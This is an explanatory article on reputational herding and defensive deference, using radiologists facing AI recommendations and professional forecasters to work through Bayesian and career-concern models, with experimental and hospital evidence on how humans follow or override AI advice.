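# Reputational herding and defensive deference to AI recommendations

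## Why might a professional follow an AI recommendation they doubt?

Reputational herding is the practice of ignoring one's own information and copying a visible opinion to look competent. Economists developed the idea for investment managers and forecasters, but it applies to anyone who sees an AI recommendation before deciding. A recommendation here is an action or answer that the system proposes, rather than just a risk score. The doctor or judge who receives it usually makes the final decision, but employers, courts and the public evaluate that decision afterwards and can often find out what the AI recommended. Defensive deference means following a recommendation one doubts because being wrong alone would have worse personal consequences than being wrong with the AI. Concern for reputation can also lead people to override (decide against) advice they should have taken.

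Much of the evidence comes from medicine, partly because physicians have adopted AI so quickly. The American Medical Association found that more than 80 per cent of physicians use AI professionally, up from 38 per cent in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*).

### One scan, four outcomes

Suppose an AI system recommends reporting a chest scan as clear, but the radiologist reading the same scan suspects a small lesion. The radiologist can follow the recommendation and sign the scan off, or override it and call the patient back for more tests. Some months later, an evaluator, such as a head of department, a future employer or a jury, judges the radiologist. By then the evaluator knows what the AI recommended, what the radiologist did and whether there was a lesion. The evaluator does not know the radiologist's private signal, which is what the radiologist alone saw or inferred on the day.

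| | AI right: no lesion | AI wrong: lesion present |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist followed** | Correct report. The evaluator learns little, because a radiologist who saw nothing and one who swallowed a doubt would both have signed it. | Missed lesion. The radiologist either failed to see it or saw it and kept quiet. The AI's identical mistake suggests that the scan was hard. |
| **Radiologist overrode** | False alarm. The radiologist misread the scan with the correct answer on the screen. | Lesion caught. The radiologist saw something that the AI missed, which is good evidence of skill. |

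A radiologist who overrides the AI puts their own reading on the record, which following the AI would have hidden, so an override is something of a gamble with their reputation. Evaluators also know the outcome when they judge the decision, and a smudge that was faint at the time can then look like an obvious tumour. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes how this hindsight leads radiologists who review an old error to underestimate how difficult the original diagnosis was.

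### Four reasons for the same signature

The radiologist might sign off the scan simply because the AI's reading is better evidence than their own. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new information, shows when this is the case. Suppose that half of 1,000 difficult scans contain a lesion, that the radiologist reads 80 per cent of the scans correctly and the AI 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent. The radiologist will suspect a lesion while the AI clears the scan in 500 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 120 of the scans with a lesion and 500 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 70 of those without one. When they disagree in this way, the probability of a lesion is therefore 120 out of 190, or 63 per cent.

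If the two accuracies were swapped, the probability of a lesion would fall to 37 per cent, and a radiologist who cared only about choosing the more likely answer would side with the AI. With the original accuracies but a base rate of one lesion in ten scans, the probability would be 16 per cent. But a missed tumour usually does far more harm than a needless callback, so a conscientious radiologist might call the patient back at 37 per cent or even at 16. "Doubting" the recommendation is therefore best understood as thinking that an override would serve the patient better, whichever answer is more likely.

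AI tools differ in how often they are better evidence than a professional's own judgment. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested one on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a brittle-bone disease. Five or more radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76, mostly because the AI had missed a fracture. A lone radiologist's doubt is weaker evidence than a majority's, but the result shows that a "clear" from software can deserve doubt. The assumption that the radiologist and the AI make independent mistakes is also generous, since both look at the same image. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) cites an experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists neglect this overlap. The same radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so professionals can err by following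 AI too little as well as too much.

Habit or inattention can look the same as defensive deference. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The AI product was simulated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital.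 The initial run of correct suggestions also gave readers a fair reason to trust later ones, so some of the fall in accuracy may reflect sincere belief.

A professional may also follow the AI because overriding it takes more work. Signing off a scan the AI has called clear takes little effort, whereas calling a patient back means describing the finding, ordering tests and explaining the disagreement. Richard Anderson, who runs The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, discusses in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) what physicians should document whenever they choose not to follow an AI recommendation. This documentation may be prudent, but it adds to the work of an override. A tired radiologist with forty scans to go may reasonably decide that a faint suspicion isn't worth pursuing.

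Unlike the other reasons, fear of blame leads to defensive deference. The radiologist has looked properly, weighed the AI's answer, and thinks the patient ought to come back, but signs off anyway. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a model by Dai and colleagues in which a physician who consults an AI in an uncertain case and then departs from its recommendation may face legal risk if something goes wrong. Physicians in the model respond by overusing the AI when they expect it to agree with them, so the fear also affects which cases they bring to it. Lawsuits involving AI remain scarce; Anderson has seen almost none, but physicians may still fear being sued. Experiments with jurors bear on the separate question of whether following the AI actually protects them.

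### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the motive

All four motives look the same in a hospital's records, where each appears as a scan signed off as clear. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans from one hospital system, read by 389 radiologists before and after the system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97 per cent of the time when it found no clot and 84 per cent when it flagged one. They rejected 30 per cent of its positive flags in the first year and 12 per cent by the second.

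That fall could mean that radiologists learned how accurate the AI was, or that they stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that institutional incentives to avoid missed diagnoses and liability may have contributed. They cannot tell from their data how much of the fall each explanation accounts for.

Later scans only partly show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Some patients were diagnosed with a clot although the AI had found none, and had another scan within 30 days. In 54 per cent of those cases, the radiologist and the AI then agreed that there was no clot, and in 31 per cent the radiologist overrode the AI again. The 54 per cent may include both false alarms and real clots that had cleared after treatment. Nobody recorded the cases in which a radiologist suspected a clot but didn't report it, which are the ones that matter for defensive deference.

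Economists have had the same problem in financial markets. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) point out that investors may buy the same assets because they copy one another or because they have all read the same news, and that researchers can rarely tell which from trading records. They particularly note the lack of data on what market participants privately expected.

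In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a mammogram rating after seeing the AI's output. Their answers were split fairly evenly among having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. Not many people would volunteer that they were afraid of being sued, so self-reports probably understate fear of blame.

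A more promising approach is to measure belief and action separately. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases, some with a deliberately wrong AI risk estimate. The residents classified each case and recommended what to do about it. Wrong estimates cut the share of correct recommendations from 84 to 67 per cent. Correct classifications fell less, from 73 to 62 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Atman and colleagues infer that trainees who identify a lesion correctly may still let the AI sway what they do about it.

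Defensive deference would produce a gap like this. But the averages do not show that the same resident classified a case correctly and then mismanaged it, and the residents answered anonymously about hypothetical patients, so nobody could have blamed them. To isolate fear of blame, an experimenter would need to keep the case and the AI the same and change only who learns of the decision.

### How reputation enters

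The suspicion that reputation rewards conformity is much older than AI. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes considered the long-term investor whose funds "are managed by committees or boards or banks". Such an investor looks rash to most people. Success only confirms that impression, and short-run failure is met with little mercy. Keynes therefore remarked that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally", and the literature on reputational herding descends from this remark.

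Keynes's evaluators are harsher than the one in the radiologist's case, who gives credit for a lesion caught against the AI's advice. Timing may explain part of the difference. Oprea argues in *How will they fare on "Judgment Day"?* that evaluators give conformity more weight the longer the truth takes to emerge, because they have little else to judge by in the meantime. An investment's merit can take decades to become clear, whereas a lesion usually becomes apparent sooner.

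People try to look able to those who evaluate them because their future pay and position depend on it. The economist Bengt Holmström modelled this motive, now known as career concerns. In his model, a manager's results are the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the results, and neither they nor the manager knows the manager's ability at the start. Good results raise employers' estimate of that ability, and with it next year's pay, so the manager works hard even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, but the manager keeps it up because slackening would make them look less able than they are. Heinsalu (2018), in a corrigendum to Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, corrected some mathematical errors and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

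The same reasoning applies to the scan. Suppose half of all radiologists are able and read 90 per cent of difficult scans correctly, while the other half read 70 per cent correctly, which gives the 80 per cent average used earlier. No radiologist knows which group they belong to. An evaluator initially puts the chance that a given radiologist is able at 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one correct reading raises that to 0.45/0.80, or 56 per cent, and one mistaken reading lowers it to 0.05/0.20, or 25 per cent.

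The radiologist now disagrees with the AI and puts the chance of a lesion at 63 per cent. If the evaluator takes every report as an honest reading, overriding the AI gives the radiologist an expected reputation of 0.63 × 56 + 0.37 × 25, or about 45 per cent. Following the AI gives about 37 per cent, so the radiologist does better by reporting honestly.

Suppose instead that the evaluator expects every radiologist to follow the AI whatever they see. Following the AI then reveals nothing about skill, so the radiologist's reputation stays at 50 per cent even if a tumour turns up. An override still reveals the radiologist's own reading and, if the evaluator takes it as sincere, is still worth about 45 per cent. The radiologist now does better by copying the AI, although the scan and the radiologist's skill are the same as before.

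Both situations are equilibria because each party's behaviour is best for it given what the others correctly expect. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, reserve the term "reputational herding" for cases where people ignore their private signals even in the most informative equilibrium. This example doesn't qualify, because it also has an honest equilibrium. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, built the best-known model in which managers ignore their private signals.

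Ottaviani and Sørensen also distinguish reputational herding from statistical herding, in which people copy a visible opinion because it is better evidence than their own private information. Either kind can occur without the other. A radiologist who sides with an AI because it is more accurate is herding statistically, and the patient may well benefit. Siding with it to look competent, however, withholds information that the patient needed.

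A wish to look able can also lead professionals to override the AI. The most flattering outcome in the table is catching a lesion against the AI's advice, and a radiologist who never overrides may start to look replaceable. In the field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers feared that relying on AI would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgment. Fear of liability can also lead professionals to reject AI advice. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports an argument that the threat of a lawsuit ties physicians to the customary standard of care, so they may reject an AI recommendation that departs from custom, even if it is better. Economists use the term anti-herding for moving further from a visible opinion than one's honest belief warrants, and Oprea notes that the incentive to do so grows as people learn more about their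 own ability. The same wish to look able can therefore lead one radiologist to sign off a scan they doubt and another to disagree with the AI needlessly.

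## When does wanting to look able lead people to copy?

When the AI was right on 70 per cent of scans, reporting honestly was best for the radiologist's career as long as the evaluator expected honesty. Scharfstein and Stein asked when managers would instead copy a colleague, even though their employers start out trusting them. They found that this depends on whether able people make the same mistakes.

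### Two managers and one project

Two managers, A and B, each decide whether to invest in the same project, which will either succeed or fail. Each manager is either able or less able, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. Each manager receives a private signal that the project is good or bad. An able manager's signal tends to be right, while a less able manager's is noise. Two able managers always receive the same signal, so either both signals are right or both are wrong.

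A decides first. B sees A's decision but not A's signal, and then decides. The project's result becomes public whether or not anyone invested, and employers revise their opinion of both managers. The managers care only about what employers think of them.

Suppose that half of managers are able, that an able manager's signal is right 90 per cent of the time, and that the project is as likely to succeed as to fail. Manager A receives a bad signal and stays out. Manager B then receives a good one. B's reputation, the probability employers assign to B being able, starts at 0.50. If employers assume that both managers follow their own signals, B's reputation rises to 0.66 if both are right and to 0.60 if only B is right. It falls to 0.33 if both are wrong and to 0.07 if only B is wrong.

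The gap between the last two figures is the blame-sharing effect. Two able managers would have agreed, so if B invests alone and the project fails, employers know that at least one of the two managers is not able, and that B was wrong. If both stay out of a project that succeeds, they may well both be able and have received the same misleading signal.

B's good signal and A's bad one cancel out, so the project has even odds of success. Investing therefore gives B an expected reputation of 0.33, the average of 0.60 and 0.07, while staying out gives 0.50, so B stays out. If able managers made their mistakes independently, B's reputation would be 0.64 when right and 0.17 when wrong, whatever A had done, and B would be indifferent between the two choices. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, separates B's incentive to be right, whatever A did, from B's incentive to agree with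 A, whatever happens to the project. At even odds, B is equally likely to be right either way, so the incentive to agree decides B's choice.

Employers who understand this will expect B to copy, so B's reputation stays at 0.50 whatever happens to the project. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability. They add that B's imitation also protects A, but that seems doubtful, because employers who know that B would have copied whatever A did learn nothing about A from the copy.

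Bikhchandani and Sharma also note that the model holds the price of the investment fixed. In a stock market, early buyers push the price up, which may give later ones less reason to join in. A diagnosis has no price, so the model may suit radiology better than share trading.

### Copying without shared mistakes

Because B was indifferent when errors were independent, Scharfstein and Stein concluded that copying requires able people's errors to be correlated. Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that B was indifferent only because of the starting odds. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that able and less able managers are equally likely to receive a good signal, so managers can't learn anything about their own ability from the signal alone. In the symmetric version of the model, this assumption holds only if success and failure are equally likely at the start.

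Suppose instead that the project has a 55 per cent chance of success and that errors are independent. A manager of unknown ability is right 70 per cent of the time, the average of 90 and 50. If A invests, the probability of success rises to 74 per cent. B's bad signal then brings it back to 55 per cent, which is still better than even. B wants to be right, so B invests despite the bad signal.

The general condition is simple. The public belief is the probability of success given everything except B's own signal, so it includes both the background odds and A's decision. B's expected accuracy is the chance that a manager of unknown ability has the right signal. In the symmetric case, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if

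1 − expected accuracy ≤ public belief ≤ expected accuracy.

When employers expect honesty and errors are independent, a correct decision always earns B the same good reputation and a wrong one the same bad reputation. B therefore picks whichever answer is more likely to be correct, and goes against the public belief only if B's own signal is strong enough to outweigh it. Here the signal is 70 per cent accurate and the public belief is 74 per cent, so B follows the public belief.

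Moreno de Barreda's slides end by asking whether this is really herding, which is a fair question because B is simply choosing the likelier answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that reputational and statistical herding produce the same decisions when a success gains as much as a failure loses. The decisions can differ when the gain and loss are unequal. If a project has a 55 per cent chance of gaining £1 million and otherwise loses £2 million, it loses £350,000 on average, so an investor who knew what B knew would stay out. B invests anyway, because B's career depends on being right more often than wrong, regardless of the size of the loss.

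### An AI in the first manager's place

Neither paper deals with AI, so applying the models to it extends the theory. The AI's recommendation takes the place of A's decision and the radiologist takes the place of B. An AI has no career to protect, and trials may already have measured its accuracy, but neither difference affects the condition for honest reporting, which depends only on how far the recommendation moves the public belief.

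In the earlier example the radiologist was, on average, more accurate than the AI. Here the AI is more accurate. Half of all radiologists are able and read 90 per cent of difficult scans correctly, the other half read 60 per cent correctly, and none of them knows which group they belong to. Their expected accuracy is therefore 75 per cent, while the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the scans contain a lesion, and the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's.

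The AI clears a scan on which the radiologist sees a lesion. In 1,000 scans this happens 500 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 75 times when there is a lesion and 500 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 100 times when there isn't. The chance of a lesion is therefore 75 out of 175, or 43 per cent.

Suppose the evaluator expects honesty. One correct reading raises the radiologist's reputation from 0.50 to 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, and one mistake lowers it to 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. The two choices then compare as follows:

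- Reporting the lesion gives an expected reputation of 0.43 × 0.60 + 0.57 × 0.20 = 0.37.
- Copying the AI gives 0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.20 = 0.43. (The match with the 43 per cent chance of a lesion is a coincidence.)

Honesty fails, as the condition predicts, because the public belief of 80 per cent exceeds the radiologist's expected accuracy of 75.

The radiologist's own best estimate of the chance that they are able is also 0.37. Less able radiologists disagree with a good AI more often, so disagreeing with it is mild evidence of being less able. Overriding the AI reveals the disagreement to others, which the radiologist can avoid by copying.

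A partly honest arrangement isn't stable either. Even if the evaluator expected radiologists to report only some of their suspicions, copying would still yield at least 0.43, compared with 0.37 for an override. The evaluator therefore ends up expecting every radiologist to sign off whatever the AI clears, and the signature carries no information about the scan. The change can also be abrupt. A rise in the AI's accuracy from 74 to 76 per cent would cross the threshold, and the hospital could lose its radiologists' independent readings.

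How common lesions are matters as much as how good the AI is. If only one scan in ten contained a lesion, an AI clearance would raise the public belief that the scan was clear to 97 per cent, and the radiologist would copy it. An AI flag would raise the probability of a lesion only to 31 per cent, which lies between 25 and 75, so the radiologist could report honestly either way. When lesions are rare, radiologists are therefore under pressure to copy mainly when the AI clears a scan. The hospital records of pulmonary embolism scans fit this pattern, since radiologists agreed with the AI's negative results more often than with its positive ones. But radiologists who didn't care about their careers would probably have done much the same, because most patients don't have a clot.

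### When copying harms the patient

If a missed lesion and a false alarm were equally bad, copying the AI would not harm the patient. With a 43 per cent chance of a lesion, "no lesion" is the more likely answer, so a radiologist who cared only about the patient would also report no lesion. Anyone who later relied on the report as a second opinion would still be worse off, because it would only repeat the AI's opinion.

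In practice, a missed lesion usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Calling the patient back is the better choice whenever the chance of a lesion exceeds 1/(1 + C), where C is the harm from a miss divided by the harm from a false alarm. At a 43 per cent chance, calling back is better for any C above about 1.3. Suppose C is 20. Among the 175 scans on which the radiologist sees a lesion and the AI does not, copying the AI spares 100 patients a needless callback but misses 75 lesions. The net harm equals that of 1,400 false alarms.

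Copying does no harm in the opposite disagreement, when the AI flags a lesion that the radiologist can't see. The chance of a lesion is then 57 per cent, so following the AI is right both for the patient and for the radiologist's reputation. In the 175 scans of this kind, copying catches 100 lesions and causes 75 needless callbacks. Copying does harm only when the AI clears a scan and the radiologist doubts it, because the reward for being right then conflicts with the patient's interest.

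### How much depends on the assumptions

Taken literally, the condition for honesty implies that radiologists in most screening programmes would not report the lesions they see, even without an AI. Nearly all the scans are clear, so "clear" is almost always the safest answer. Radiologists do report lesions, so the model leaves out something important.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, note that Scharfstein and Stein departed from Holmström's original model by assuming that the truth comes out whatever the expert reports. In radiology, the truth may never come out, and whether it does depends partly on the radiologist's decision. Calling the patient back leads to tests that usually settle the question, but if the radiologist signs off the scan as normal, a lesion may go unnoticed for years, or the patient may move to another hospital.

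Copying the AI's clearance is safer for a radiologist when missed lesions stay hidden. In the running example, copying would yield about 0.50 instead of 0.43 if half of all missed lesions never came to light, and 0.57 if no missed lesion ever did. An override would still yield 0.37. In the earlier example, where the AI was the weaker reader, honesty beat copying by 45 per cent to 37, but copying would also yield about 45 per cent if half the misses stayed hidden. The effect encourages radiologists to answer "clear" rather than to follow the AI in general. When the AI flags a lesion that the radiologist doubts, following it leads to tests that could expose a mistake, so a radiologist worried about exposure would be tempted to override.

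The model also assumes that people care only about reputation. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, ran a laboratory test of the single-reporter version. Each ball had a coloured shell, which the reporter could see, and a hidden core, whose colour the reporter had to report on. The shell always matched the core in one urn and gave no clue to it in the other. The reporter didn't know which urn the ball had come from, and earned more when an evaluator gave a higher probability to the informative urn.

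Shells matched the colour of their cores 75 per cent of the time on average, the same accuracy as the radiologists. In one treatment, eight cores in ten were blue, so a reporter who saw an orange shell faced a 43 per cent chance that the core was orange. This is exactly the radiologist's position, and in theory honest reporting is impossible there. In the other treatment, six cores in ten were blue, so the chance was 67 per cent and honest reporting was possible.

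Reporters were more truthful in the second treatment, as the theory predicts. But they still misreported often, and learned to tell the truth only when they faced computerised evaluators that treated every report as truthful. In an earlier version of *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a large share of reports were truthful even when reporters would have gained by lying. The theory therefore seems to be right about the direction of the effect but not about the sharp threshold. In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the outcome is uncertain, since experts whose clients already have accurate information are less useful and less trustworthy. By that reasoning, a hospital should put less weight on a radiologist's agreement with its AI as the AI improves.

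The laboratory participants had no patients to consider, and I expect this to matter a great deal because the reputational stakes in the running example are small. Honest reporting lowers the radiologist's expected reputation by 0.06 if the evaluator expects honesty and by 0.13 if the evaluator expects copying. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, each override spares patients, on average, the harm of eight false alarms. A radiologist wouldn't need to be unusually altruistic to accept the loss of reputation for that benefit. Fear of looking incompetent would keep the radiologist from voicing most doubts only if the career penalty were much heavier than a slightly lower opinion, or if the radiologist cared rather little about the patient.

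Finally, the model allows only two answers and two signals, so every suspicion is equally strong. Real suspicions range from a faint shadow to an obvious mass. If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, its clearance outweighs a suspicion that would, on its own, make a lesion 75 per cent likely, but not one that would make it 95 per cent likely. In the second case, a lesion is still 83 per cent likely after the AI's clearance. If being right always brings the same reward, concern for reputation leads radiologists to withhold their weaker suspicions but still report the strongest. This is probably much of the reason radiologists in screening programmes speak up at all.

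Finer distinctions don't restore full honesty, though. Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2000 paper adds a third, non-committal signal to the model. Unless such signals are common, the second manager still copies the first, even when their errors are independent and the starting odds are 50-50. Their 2006 paper shows that when signals vary continuously, experts can almost never convey everything they know. In its main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people already expected, because an extreme report suggests poor information. In equilibrium, they convey only a coarse message, such as "suspicious" or "clear". Professionals who publish a number have more room for such shading.

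Even a manager who is certain of the truth may copy a mistaken predecessor if able people's signals are correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) give an example in which some signals reveal the truth with certainty. If errors are independent, a manager who receives such a signal contradicts a mistaken predecessor. Suppose instead that two able managers always see the same thing, and that the first manager, A, is 80 per cent likely to be able. Able managers receive a certain signal in 20 per cent of cases and less able ones in 10 per cent. If the second manager, B, receives one, contradicts A and proves to be right, B's reputation falls from 0.50 to 0.31. Two able managers would have agreed, and A is probably able, so B probably isn't. The example is extreme because it requires able people never to disagree, but it shows how much the incentive to copy can depend on whose errors are correlated.

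### Does an AI make the mistakes that able people make?

The running example assumed that the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose instead that able radiologists misread 30 per cent of the scans the AI gets wrong and 5 per cent of those it gets right. They still read 90 per cent of all scans correctly. Less able radiologists misread 40 per cent of both kinds. If the evaluator expects the radiologist to be honest, the radiologist's reputation after each outcome is as follows.

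| Outcome | Independent errors | Able radiologists share some of the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with the AI | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Right, against the AI | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Wrong, with the AI | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Wrong, against the AI | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The chance of a lesion after a disagreement hardly changes, at 42 per cent. But an override now gives an expected reputation of 0.29 and copying gives 0.54, so the gap has grown from 0.06 to 0.25. Most of the increase arises because being wrong harms a reputation much less when the AI is wrong too. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that copying can occur without correlation, but correlation can make a slight incentive to copy much stronger.

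Some evidence from finance suggests that correlation has this effect. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) presents a model in which experts herd more when their information is highly correlated and less when their reputations are already high. Yan compared stock analysts who had won an award with runners-up of similar ability, and the results were broadly consistent with the model.

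Whether an AI makes the same mistakes as able people seems to depend on the task. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that mammogram lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports a stronger result for skin images. The researchers trained several image-recognition networks and found that all of them misclassified the same images more often than chance would produce. They then showed these images and a set of control images to expert dermatologists. The experts' accuracy fell sharply on the misclassified images, and they agreed with one another less. Poor image quality and visual artefacts explained part of the overlap. A dermatologist who went along with the AI on one of these images could reasonably say that most colleagues would have struggled too.

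Other tasks show much less overlap. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic legal evidence, using 999 images. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters were right and wrong on exactly the same images. The models' correlations with one another were 0.66 to 0.84, but people's correlations with any single model were only 0.26 to 0.34. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) suggests, on thin evidence, that its system's errors may differ from radiologists' own. Of 369 corrections to AI-generated reports, 295 were each made by only one of the three reviewing radiologists, which could simply mean that radiologists disagree about what counts as an error.

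The theory depends on whether able professionals fail on the AI's hard cases nearly as often as less able ones do, and none of these comparisons measures exactly that. The skin image comparison comes closest, but it has no group of novices, so it can't show how much a mistake on one of those images would reveal about skill. In children with brittle bones, by contrast, the AI missed fractures that most radiologists saw. A radiologist who followed the AI in one of those cases would have made a mistake that most colleagues avoided, and an evaluator who knew this would have little reason to be lenient.

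So copying an AI's mistake should hurt a radiologist's reputation less when the mistake came from a blurred or ambiguous image than when it came from a weakness specific to the AI, such as a disease that was rare in its training data. The radiologist often can't tell which kind of case they are looking at, and the evaluator may not know either. If the evaluator assumes that any scan the AI misread was difficult, they will excuse both kinds of mistake, and the radiologist then has a reason to copy the AI even where its errors are very different from those of a good radiologist.

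## Do professional forecasters copy the consensus or move away from it?

A radiologist who must report "lesion" or "no lesion" can only follow the AI or contradict it. People who forecast economic growth, company earnings or exchange rates publish a number, so they can move it towards other people's opinions or exaggerate how much they disagree. They also leave a much better record than radiologists do, because their forecasts are dated, the true figure comes out whatever anyone predicted, and researchers can compare the two many thousands of times. On the whole, forecasters seem to publish numbers that are further from the consensus (the average of the forecasts that others have already published) than their honest beliefs are, though some of that distance may be random error.

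### One signal, three forecasts

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, work out what the same forecaster would publish under three rewards. Suppose the public forecast for next year's growth is 2.0 per cent, while one forecaster's private estimate is 4.0 per cent. The public forecast has a precision of 3 and the private estimate a precision of 1. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a source with higher precision tends to be closer to the truth.

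A forecaster whose pay depends only on accuracy reports the average of the two, weighted by precision:

honest forecast = (1 × 4.0 + 3 × 2.0) / (1 + 3) = 2.5.

Now suppose that clients judge the forecaster by how good the private research seems to have been, and that they expect honest reports. From a forecast of 2.5, they can infer a signal of 4.0. But the forecaster expects growth of about 2.5, so a signal of 4.0 will probably look far off. A signal of 2.5 would look better, and an honest forecaster with that signal would have published (1 × 2.5 + 3 × 2.0) / 4 = 2.125, so the forecaster publishes 2.125. Forecasters can shade their forecasts this way even without rivals to copy, as long as there is a public forecast to move towards.

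A winner-take-all contest has the opposite effect. The forecaster closest to the outcome wins, and shares the prize with anyone equally close. Since every forecaster gives some weight to the public figure, forecasts crowd around 2.0 and thin out further away. Moving slightly above 2.5 hardly lowers the chance of being right, because the forecaster's bell curve is flat at its peak, but it leaves fewer winners to share with. Once all the forecasters reason this way, each gives the private signal a weight of

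(√(τ² + 4τν) − τ) / 2ν,

where τ is the precision of the private signal and ν that of the public forecast. Here the weight is (√13 − 1) / 6, or 0.43, compared with 0.25 for an honest forecaster, and the published forecast is 2.87.

The *Wall Street Journal* runs a well-known forecasting contest and usually writes an article about the winner. The ordinary market for forecasts can work in a similar way. *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States* (Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann, 2012) describes a model by Laster, Bennett and Geoum in which forecasters have two kinds of client. Regular clients want accuracy over many years, while occasional clients buy from whoever was right last time. Forecasters who were right together split the occasional clients' money, so an extreme forecast that nobody else made can pay well even though it is usually wrong.

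Most forecasters probably feel both pressures. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two rewards and find that forecasters are honest only if the pressures happen to balance. With the numbers above, their model implies a forecast of 2.64 if reputation has a weight of one-fifth, 2.5 if it has about 27 per cent and 2.33 if it has one-third. These exact weights mean little because they depend on how the model scales the rewards, but the example shows how easily the same person could move toward the consensus or away from it.

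### Why shading defeats itself

Publishing 2.125 impresses only clients who take forecasts at face value. Clients who expected the shading would read 2.125 as a signal of 4.0, and the forecaster would then have a reason to shade further. If the forecaster published a different number for each signal, clients could work back to the signal, and the forecaster would always prefer them to infer a less extreme one. Experts therefore convey only a coarse message in equilibrium.

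In the simplest case, the forecaster reveals only whether the private signal was above or below the public forecast of 2.0. A forecaster with a signal above 2.0 has no reason to lie, because growth is then more likely to be above 2.0 than below it. Clients expect growth of 2.23 when they hear "high" and 1.77 when they hear "low", and these expectations are unbiased because they match average growth after each message. But forecasters with signals of 4.0 and 2.1 both say "high", even though their honest forecasts would have been 2.5 and 2.03.

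In this example, the vague message provides about 64 per cent of the improvement in accuracy (measured by mean squared error) that honest reporting would bring, and a reader who is told only "high" cannot recover the signal. Exaggeration in a contest does less lasting damage because each signal still leads to a different forecast. A reader who knows the weights can work back from 2.87 to the signal of 4.0 and then to the honest forecast of 2.5.

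Ottaviani and Sørensen note that some shading may persist if clients are not fully rational, or if forecasters care about accuracy as well as reputation. They also find that forecasters report honestly again if clients commit in advance to judging them only by the distance between forecast and outcome. Without that commitment, honest reporting breaks down because clients use everything they know to infer a forecaster's talent.

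### How to tell herding from agreement

Forecasts that lie close together don't prove copying, just as investors' purchases of the same assets don't. In the example, honest forecasters with private signals anywhere from 1.0 to 5.0 would publish forecasts between 1.75 and 2.75, because each puts three-quarters of the weight on the same public figure. Forecasters may also copy because other people's numbers are informative, which is statistical herding. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* reports on randomised experiments at Estimize, an open website for earnings forecasts. Seeing other people's forecasts made individual users more accurate but made their consensus less accurate.

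In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) devised a test that avoids this problem. An honest best estimate should be too high about as often as it is too low, whether it is above or below the consensus. If forecasters shade their estimates towards the consensus, the outcome will fall on the side of the forecast away from the consensus more than half the time. This will happen less than half the time if they exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

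The test therefore has three steps:

1. Take the forecasts above the consensus and find the share that proved too high.
2. Take the forecasts below the consensus and find the share that proved too low.
3. Average the two shares to get a statistic called S.

S is 0.5 for honest forecasts, lower for herding and higher for anti-herding. The table applies the test to the running example, with the public forecast of 2.0 as the consensus. The last column averages over all the private signals the forecaster might have received.

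| Forecaster | Forecast after a signal of 4.0 | Chance that it proves too high | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Shading towards the public forecast | 2.125 | 23% | 0.37 |
| Competing in a contest | 2.87 | 77% | 0.63 |
| Vague ("high" or "low") | 2.23 | 29% | 0.50 |

The vague forecaster passes the test, because S measures bias and vague reports are unbiased. So even when S is 0.5, forecasters may be withholding information to protect their reputations.

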